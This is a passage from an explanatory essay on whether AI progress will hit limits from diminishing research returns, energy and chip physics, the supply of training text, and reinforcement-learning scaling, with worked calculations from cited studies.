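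A different reply is that ideas are as easy to find as ever, but businesses have become worse at profiting from them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to American firms over more than four decades. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, and so did breakthrough patents, those that later inventions built on. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 per cent typically got about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by 2016.

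These findings are hard to reconcile with a general decline in inventiveness. But even at the later figure, a firm that doubles its spending gets only about 39 per cent more patents, so each firm still faces diminishing returns. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a study of manufacturing, also found that research had become more productive, but inferred that its results become obsolete sooner.

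The dispute affects how much AI researchers could achieve. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy is to add researchers, and AI could supply huge numbers of them. If the obstacle is getting inventions adopted, adding researchers would not remove it.

### Growth that slows down but never stops

Knowledge can grow without limit even if its rate of growth keeps falling. Gains that keep halving, as in Chalmers's example, add up to a limited total. But if a field gains 1 unit of knowledge in its first year, ½ in its second, ⅓ in its third, and so on, its total eventually passes any number, even though its gains also shrink towards zero. The total grows slowly, roughly as a logarithm, passing 10 in the 12,367th year and 20 after about 272 million years.

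The usual equation for research makes the same point. Fort and colleagues give it as

new knowledge per year = δ*HA*¹⁻ᵝ,

where *A* is existing knowledge, *H* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and β measures how much harder discovery gets as knowledge accumulates. Take a fixed number of researchers. If β is 0, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it grows by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If β is 2, it grows roughly as the square root of time. It has no ceiling in any of these cases.

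AI would change the number of researchers. If *H* grew in proportion to *A*, because better AI meant more and better AI researchers, the percentage growth rate would rise over time when β was below 1, stay constant when β was 1, and fall when β was above 1. Knowledge would grow without limit in all three cases, but it would explode only when β was below 1. The calculation also assumes that the researchers never have to wait for experiments.

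Economic data may already show the kind of growth that slows but never stops. Economists often track technology through total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, set American productivity at 1 in 1947 and find that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That yearly rise was 2.5 per cent at first, 1.25 per cent after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1 per cent after 60 years. A straight line fitted to the years up to 1983 predicted the following decades much better than an exponential curve fitted to the same years.

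Productivity is a crude measure of knowledge. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold. The steps by which productivity grows can also change size, and *Additive Growth*, an earlier paper by Philippon, finds that they did so in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, an online post, argues from the longer record that people usually get better at finding ideas faster than the ideas get harder to find, and that the slowdown of the past 50 years is the exception. AI could make the steps larger again, but a line fitted to past data can't predict that.

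If Rescher's law holds, knowledge grows with the logarithm of information. A logarithm has no upper bound, but steady growth in knowledge would require information to keep multiplying, and that information has to be stored somewhere. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, about 119 doublings would produce more bits than there are atoms in the Earth. A learner could discard data once it had a theory that explained them, which is a good reason to value explanations as highly as Deutsch does. But it would still need physical resources for computation, and *Realism and infinity*, an essay on his book, expresses doubt that physics allows infinite computation.

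## The view that energy and computing hardware set the limit

A computer uses electricity for every theory it tests and every game it plays against itself. Some people therefore expect the growth of intelligence to depend in the end on energy and on the chips that use it to compute.

Most of the energy goes into charging and discharging a chip's wires and transistors. To change a 0 to a 1, the chip moves electric charge onto a wire, and to change it back, the chip lets the charge drain away. This turns the energy into heat. A wire at voltage *V* uses about *CV*² joules each time it is charged and discharged, where *C* is the charge it holds per volt. (A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second.) Based on figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a typical wire in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is about 240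 nanometres long and uses roughly 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each time.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Shorter wires and lower voltages reduce this energy use, but in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified a minimum that remains as long as a computer discards information. A single gas molecule in a box can store a bit, with the left half meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on. A piston can do this by slowly pushing in from the right until it reaches the middle of the box.

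The molecule resists by bouncing off the piston. In a volume *v* it exerts a pressure of *kT*/*v*, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve a box of volume *V* is therefore

∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v*, from *V*/2 to *V*, = *kT* ln 2.

The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the heat comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The same minimum applies to any kind of bit, because erasure reduces two possible states to one, and the lost information has to end up in the surroundings. The wire in the H100 uses about 8,000 times as much energy.

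A computer that never erased anything could avoid the energy loss that erasure causes. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out the inputs from an output of 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate leaves the first bit alone and sets the second to 1 if the two bits differ and to 0 if they match. Applying it twice restores the original pair. A machine made of reversible gates could work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. In principle it could use as little energy per step as its builders liked, but it would need extra memory and steps, and it would have to run slowly.

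Quantum mechanics sets a far higher limit on speed. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if it used all the energy in its mass.

### How far present chips could improve

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary silicon chips could become without reversible computing. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

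energy per operation = *QN* + *cLNV*².

Here *Q* is the energy to switch one transistor, *N* is both the number of transistors that switch and the number of wires that charge, *c* is a wire's capacitance per metre, *L* is its length and *V* is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, and sampled values at random from those ranges.

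Their middle estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They assumed that an operation on 16-bit numbers takes 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². On this estimate, there is an even chance that efficiency stops improving before it rises another 207-fold. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction. Chips have recently doubled their efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

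That would still leave room for much larger AI systems. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at this limit, running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ operations. This is about ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Engineers may also find ways around a practical limit that looks firm. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin warned in 2023 that memory was becoming the bottleneck, because chips' calculating speed had grown 90,000-fold in 20 years while the rate at which they could fetch data had grown only 30-fold. She wrote that if memory speed proved to be the deciding limit, the world might not get GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025. Constantin had listed some possible solutions, including stacked memory, which was much faster but expensive, and algorithms that fetch data less often.

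### Forethought's estimate of the physical limits

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, asked how much effective compute could grow if only physics stood in the way. They call their work a rough research note. Its figures, as they appear in the companion paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), are:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
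|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
| Better chips | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | Solar power and a larger share of electricity |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | about 9 more | The Sun's power |

The total is about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun.

The figure for better chips starts with an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one. The operation erases at least eight bits, and Davidson and colleagues allow ten to cover intermediate steps. At room temperature, a joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. They estimate that chips of the time performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

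Landauer's limit is well established, but ten erasures per operation is a guess, and a low one for ordinary circuits. Ho and colleagues think at least 30 transistors have to switch even for a 4-bit operation. They also expect each switch to need 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, because heat would otherwise flip bits at random. Counting only transistors, their most favourable figures give about 10¹⁸ operations per joule, roughly a thirtieth of Forethought's limit.

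The software figure has two parts. Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10²⁹ operations to train. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need about 100,000 times fewer operations, provided its operations were as useful as the brain's.

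The other seven come from guesses about how far human learning falls short of the best possible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives these ranges:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
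| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best human genetic variants | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ones gives 90 trillion, or about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the upper end to 10 orders of magnitude, partly because some of the gains may overlap, which puts the middle of the range at 7.

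The first row matters most and is hard to verify. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, but by Forethought's count it processes only a billion pieces of data in 30 years, or one a second. Language models train best with about 20 tokens per parameter, so by that standard the brain has far too little data for its size. But a second of sight and sound could as easily count as a thousand pieces of data, which would make the shortage a thousand times smaller. Forethought acknowledges that the total gains would be much bigger than any in the history of AI. For comparison, training GPT-2 became a hundred times more efficient in three years.

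Readers raised other doubts in an online discussion of *Three types of intelligence explosion*. One argued that evolution has already optimised the first years of life, when children learn how the world works, so better schooling would save little of the total. Another pointed out that the gain from a better algorithm may grow with the size of the problem, so no single number can express it. Replacing a sorting method that takes *n*² steps with one that takes *n* log₂ *n* cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million.

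Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and supposed that this share could grow a hundredfold. They also supposed that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would allow chip production on Earth to grow about 300,000 times, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude.

The figure for the whole Sun has the firmest physical basis. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times as much as reaches the Earth, so another nine orders of magnitude is a fair estimate of the energy available. Capturing all of it would require surrounding the Sun with collectors, which may not be possible.

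### Sunlight and waste heat

The Earth figure is harder to accept. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, or 0.04 watts per square metre when averaged over the year and the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, roughly 5,900 times as much. Capturing 3,000 times today's energy would take half of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Even perfect solar panels would have to cover 36 per cent of the globe, more than all its land. Panels that converted a quarter of the light could not supply enough even if they covered the entire planet.

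Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the planet has to radiate it away. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, extra heat of *H* watts per square metre warms the surface by

Δ*T* = *T*₀ [(1 + *H*/238)^¼ − 1],

where *T*₀ is the present average temperature, about 288 kelvin. If the extra energy came from nuclear reactors, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up, *H* would be 121 and the Earth would warm by about 31°C. Solar panels add less, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They add only what the Earth would have reflected, about 30 per cent of the light if the panels are perfectly black, and the warming would be about 10°C. If the factor of 3,000 applied only to electricity, roughly a sixth of the world's energy use, black panels would cause about 2°C of warming.

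These figures may be too low. When Balbi and Lingam compared their model with detailed climate simulations of industrial regions, their model gave 0.36°C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

If people accepted 1°C of warming from this source, the model would allow about 80 times today's energy from reactors or 270 times from black panels. This lowers the Earth figure from 5.5 orders of magnitude to about four, which is a large reduction in energy but a small part of Forethought's total of 23 orders of magnitude. Chips in space could radiate their heat without warming the Earth.

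At past rates of growth, waste heat would not matter for a long time. UC San Diego Today's *Outer limits diminishing resources* describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy in which continued growth in energy use heats the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy meant this as proof that such growth has to end, not as a prediction. At 2.3 per cent growth a year, energy use would take about 190 years to increase 80-fold. If robots building power plants doubled energy use every year, the same increase would take just over six years.

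Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, add that an economy can grow by using energy more productively. In their model, waste heat either never limits economic growth or does so within a few hundred years, depending on what they assume about population and innovation.

### Would a superintelligence need too much power?

The limits so far lie well beyond present technology. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan of the NeuroLinx Research Institute argue that energy already makes superintelligence impractical. The title of their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, presents this as a firm barrier. The published version, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), calls superintelligence "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future" with current computer designs. Its central equation is

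*E* = *E*_brain × *f* × *G* × *s*.

*E*_brain is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The number *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain to do the same work. *G* is how many people the machine has to match. They use all eight billion, since human achievements depend on collaboration, or a single person as an optimistic alternative. The number *s* is how far the machine has to surpass those people, which they set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

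The result depends mostly on *f*, which Stiefel and Coggan take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in ten million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. They scaled this up to a human brain and set *f* at 2.7 × 10¹³. At that value, surpassing one person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing everyone would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2 per cent of the Sun's output. Their measurements imply an *f* about four times smaller, but the project would still be infeasible at that value.

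The more serious problem is that *f* measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's biology. A computer that simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator would use vastly more energy than the calculator to add two numbers, but it can add them without simulating the calculator. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and reply that a machine would still have to perform as much computation as a brain, and that leaving out the biological detail would reduce the energy needed by perhaps a factor of 1,000. They offer little evidence for either claim.

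Forethought's guess about the brain gives a far lower value of *f*. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, and if a brain does the same amount on 12 watts, *f* is about 58. Surpassing one person threefold would then take about two kilowatts. Surpassing all eight billion people by the same factor would take about 17 terawatts, a little less than the world's present energy use. Chips 207 times as efficient would reduce this to about 80 gigawatts, or 7 per cent of American generating capacity. This calculation leaves out cooling and assumes software that uses each operation as well as a brain does. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction, but even a large error would leave *f* far below 2.7 × 10¹³.

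The usual reply to arguments like Stiefel and Coggan's is that human brains already run on little power. *But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of superintelligence, says that a whole person runs on about 100 watts, as much as a large light bulb. Estimates usually put the brain's share at about 20 watts. At that rate, 30 years of learning takes around 5,000 kilowatt-hours, about half of what a typical American home uses in a year. All the world's human brains together need 160 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the energy people use.

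This disproves any claim that general intelligence inherently needs enormous power, but Stiefel and Coggan don't make one. They think superintelligence is possible in principle and suggest building it from large organic molecules arranged like living tissue. The existence of brains doesn't show that silicon could match them, or how long it would take engineers to find out.

### What a distant limit means for this century

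Exponential growth can reach a limit many orders of magnitude away within a lifetime. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would reach a limit 23 orders of magnitude away in 23 years. But much of the recent growth came from buying more chips, which cannot continue at the same pace unless factories and power plants multiply as quickly. If growth came only from chip efficiency, which doubles every 2.7 years, it would take about 58 years to gain the 6.5 orders of magnitude needed to reach Landauer's limit, in the 2080s.

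The distance also looks shorter when measured in ability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship held, 23 orders of magnitude would amount to about eight such advances. Eight advances are far easier to imagine than a 10²³-fold increase in compute, though nobody knows what they would produce.

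Physics therefore gives little reason to expect AI to stall near human ability this century, but the same limits are compatible with both fast and slow growth, so they give little reason to expect a rapid explosion either. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months. In another, software stalls after about three orders of magnitude, and further growth depends on better chips and new factories. Energy is not yet the main cost of that growth. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that running an H100 for five years used about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price.

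## How fast do the returns to more data fall?

More chips and electricity would let AI companies train larger models for longer, but how much the models improve also depends on their data. The best measurements of how much extra data helps come from language models. Researchers have trained hundreds of them on different amounts of text and tested how well each predicts text outside its training data.

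They summarise the results in a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows. The standard one is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in a hundred would have a loss of 4.6.

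*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since even a perfect reader cannot tell how most sentences will continue. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from limited model size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. The constants *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

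Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained according to its results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured dots on a chart in the original paper, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The corrected law is

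*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

The last term gives the following values.

| Training tokens | Extra loss from limited data | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| 100 trillion | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 300 trillion | 0.011 | 0.005 |

Each tenfold increase in data removes about 57 per cent of the remaining extra loss. But it takes ten times as much new text as the previous increase, so the average new token reduces the loss by only about a twenty-third as much.

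The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the original runs, the largest of which used 500 billion tokens. The uncorrected constants would give 0.031 at 300 trillion tokens, almost three times the corrected figure.

### Why a small fall in loss matters

A small fall in loss can accompany a large improvement in what users notice. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected law predicts a loss of 1.97. Making both ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the predicted loss by about 4 per cent, to 1.89. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 also took about a hundred times more computation for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. People who used those models noticed much more improvement than a 4 per cent fall in loss might suggest.

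A small fall in a model's loss can accompany a large gain in ability, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens take little skill to predict. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 10 per cent to giving them 90 per cent, it has learned to add, but its average loss falls by only 0.0022. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 200-step task without a mistake 13 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, that rises to 37 per cent.

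But the formula doesn't show which skills improve. The same fall of 0.0022 could come from slightly better guesses about football results. The formula also describes the effect of having too little data much better than the effect of having data that leaves subjects out.

### How much text there is

The most widely used estimate of the supply, from Epoch AI, is about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*).

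Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens. They based this on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, and the average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which has 7,000 bytes of plain text, or roughly 1,750 tokens. The estimate also allows for the uncertainty in these figures. They then reduced it because experiments with filtered web text suggested that only 10 to 40 per cent of the text was good enough to train on, and multiplied it by three to five because models can be trained on the same text more than once.

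For example, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and counting those three times gives about 300 trillion. The supply of distinct, usable text is therefore probably closer to 100 trillion tokens than to the estimated 300 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would grow thirtyfold in about four years. Epoch AI forecast an 80 per cent chance that developers would reach the end of the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how far companies "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than would make the best use of the training computation. They do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tenfold. If companies had overtrained a hundredfold, they would have reached the end of the stock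 by 2025.

An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Later experiments showed that it had underestimated the supply, since carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, and repeating text did little harm.

Training sets whose sizes have been disclosed since 2024 have grown more slowly than the trend, which would put the largest at almost 60 trillion tokens by now. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, about twice the size of Llama 3's. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a target of about 20 trillion for the first phase of training a Japanese model. The leading American companies could be using much more.

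Elon Musk has said that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this, and the disclosed figures don't support it either, since 32 trillion tokens is only about a third of the probable supply of distinct text. Text is scarcer in languages other than English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If Chinese makes up the same share of tokens, the indexed web holds less than 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering.

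Models could keep improving for a time after all the text had been used. A model trained on 300 trillion tokens, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would have 15 trillion parameters. By the corrected law, its limited size would add about 0.013 to its loss, and its limited data about 0.011. Enlarging the model further could reduce the first figure towards zero but would not change the second. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models in this way could bring the same improvement as up to a further hundredfold increase in computation, after which gains would level off. They expect companies to find ways around the limit, such as synthetic data, images and video, or more efficient learning.

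### Making scarce text go further

Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the Chinchilla law counts a repeated token as though it were new. The law also cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text, called epochs, were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Their formula, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, replaces the number of tokens with an effective number,

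*D*_eff = *U* [1 + *k*(1 − e^(−*r*/*k*))].

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *r* is the number of passes after the first, and *k* controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If *k* is 15, four passes are worth as much as 3.7*U* fresh tokens, and no number of passes is worth more than 16*U*.

Later work measured the decline more closely. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and compared each with models that had read only fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

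2.7 (*D*/*N*)^0.24

epochs, where *D* counts repeats. That is four or five epochs at the usual 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Small models trained on a great deal of text, which companies like because they are cheap to run, can therefore repeat it more often.

Repeating the data beyond some point made the models worse, which Muennighoff's formula cannot predict. With half a billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Using more computation for a larger model or more epochs then raises the loss. This is a clear example of a data limit, but Chai and Xiong used only one training method, and a better method can move the limit.

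In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods by testing how good a model could become with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard training, the best loss was about 3.75, and larger models eventually did worse.

They first strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values like the one in AlphaZero's training. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then kept falling as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Next they trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. They estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 with an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size.

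Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinite models, but an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. On tests of ability, the best ensemble also beat the best standard model by about 9 per cent on average. Running many models takes a lot of computing power, but when Kim and colleagues trained one small model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, it kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

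The experiment also shows the limits of unlimited computation. The fitted curves put the loss with unlimited text at about 1.9, and at 200 million tokens the better methods closed less than a third of the gap between the standard result and that figure. The five-fold gain is also small compared with the gap between language models and people, which is at least a thousandfold.

Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the gain would persist with more. If it did, and if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, text would run out about two years later than it otherwise would. Only a succession of such improvements would remove the limit. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) and ensembling as competing with its own approach, because both are ways to use computation once the text has run out.

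### Whether progress came from data or algorithms

Each year's models have been trained on better text and have had better designs. If most of the improvement came from selecting better text from a finite stock, progress should slow as developers get closer to the best possible selection.

Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author, Han, published an experiment on this question in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest, UltraFineWeb, drew on the whole web and used a trained filter to predict which pages would improve a model.

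Patel and Han used five budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ calculations, and found the best model size for each combination. They could not compare the losses, because predictable text gives a lower loss even when the model is no better. Instead, they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and worked out how much computation each recipe or collection saved in reaching a given score.

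At the largest budget, using the 2025 text instead of the 2019 text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and using the 2025 recipe instead of GPT-2's reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Data therefore improved efficiency by about 51 per cent a year and recipes by 24 per cent.

Using the 2025 text and recipe together improved efficiency by 57 per cent a year, or about fifteenfold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give. The gains evidently overlap when measured as savings in computation, even though test scores in the full grid were close to the sum of one effect for the recipe and another for the text. The scores were also noisy and depended on the choice of tests. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps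 little with everyday multiple-choice questions.

The experiment was also very small, with a top budget about a millionth of what it takes to train a large model. Patel and Han think that small models gain more from careful selection because they have less capacity to waste. They add that better designs may have been valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. They did not test synthetic data or examples written by experts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that automated researchers could speed up progress in data selection, since they can test a new selection of text by training a model on it.

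Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They attribute most of the improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to two changes in algorithms. The first was the switch from LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time, to transformers. The second was the Chinchilla law, from which developers learned that their models were too large and trained on too little text.

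Switching from LSTMs to transformers and following the Chinchilla law both save more as the amount of computation grows. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending that trend to the amounts of computation used in 2023 gives a factor of 352. The Chinchilla law multiplies the saving by a further 3.7, and all the changes together give a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling equally, the two large changes make up 88 per cent of the total. The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, however, because the LSTM runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of a leading model in 2023.

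The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues never varied the training text, so they could not have detected a gain from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and chose the best model size every time, so even their oldest recipe benefited from the Chinchilla law. Their comparison therefore left out the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Both studies found modest gains, of less than tenfold, from later refinements to the transformer.

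An Epoch AI newsletter on software progress concludes that better data and growth in computation both played an important part. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily. Both explanations are reasons to doubt a software intelligence explosion. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might not recognise the algorithms that work best at large scale. Selecting better data takes little extra computation, but the amount of text to select from is finite.

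### Returns to practice

Reinforcement learning does not need more text, but its returns also diminish. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this with more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia chips. They found that a model's success rate on mathematics problems followed an S-shaped curve,

*S* = *S*₀ + (*M* − *S*₀) / [1 + (*H*/*C*)ᵏ].

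*S*₀ is the success rate at the start, *M* is the ceiling it approaches, and *C* is the computation used for training. *H* is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent and a *k* of 1. It reaches 40 per cent when *C* equals *H*, 56 per cent with ten times as much computation, and 59.6 per cent with a hundred times as much.

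A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half. But the curve's ceiling varied with the method. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, and using a larger model also raised it. In these experiments, more computation meant more passes over the same 53,000 or so problems, so the limited supply of problems may partly explain the ceiling.

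Ord's criticism is that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes too much computation. He bases this on charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used a hundred times as much computation to answer questions, its score on a mathematics contest rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much training. He estimates that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

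Companies could afford the early increases because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the cost of training. If it adds 1 per cent to the cost of pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total by only about 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. According to a chart from xAI, its model Grok 4 reached that point in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord thought other companies had room for perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

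A plausible cause of the inefficiency is how slowly a model gains information in reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper on reinforcement learning estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour this way than in pre-training. The information may be just as valuable, since it concerns the model's own mistakes, but the model has to do a lot of work to get it.

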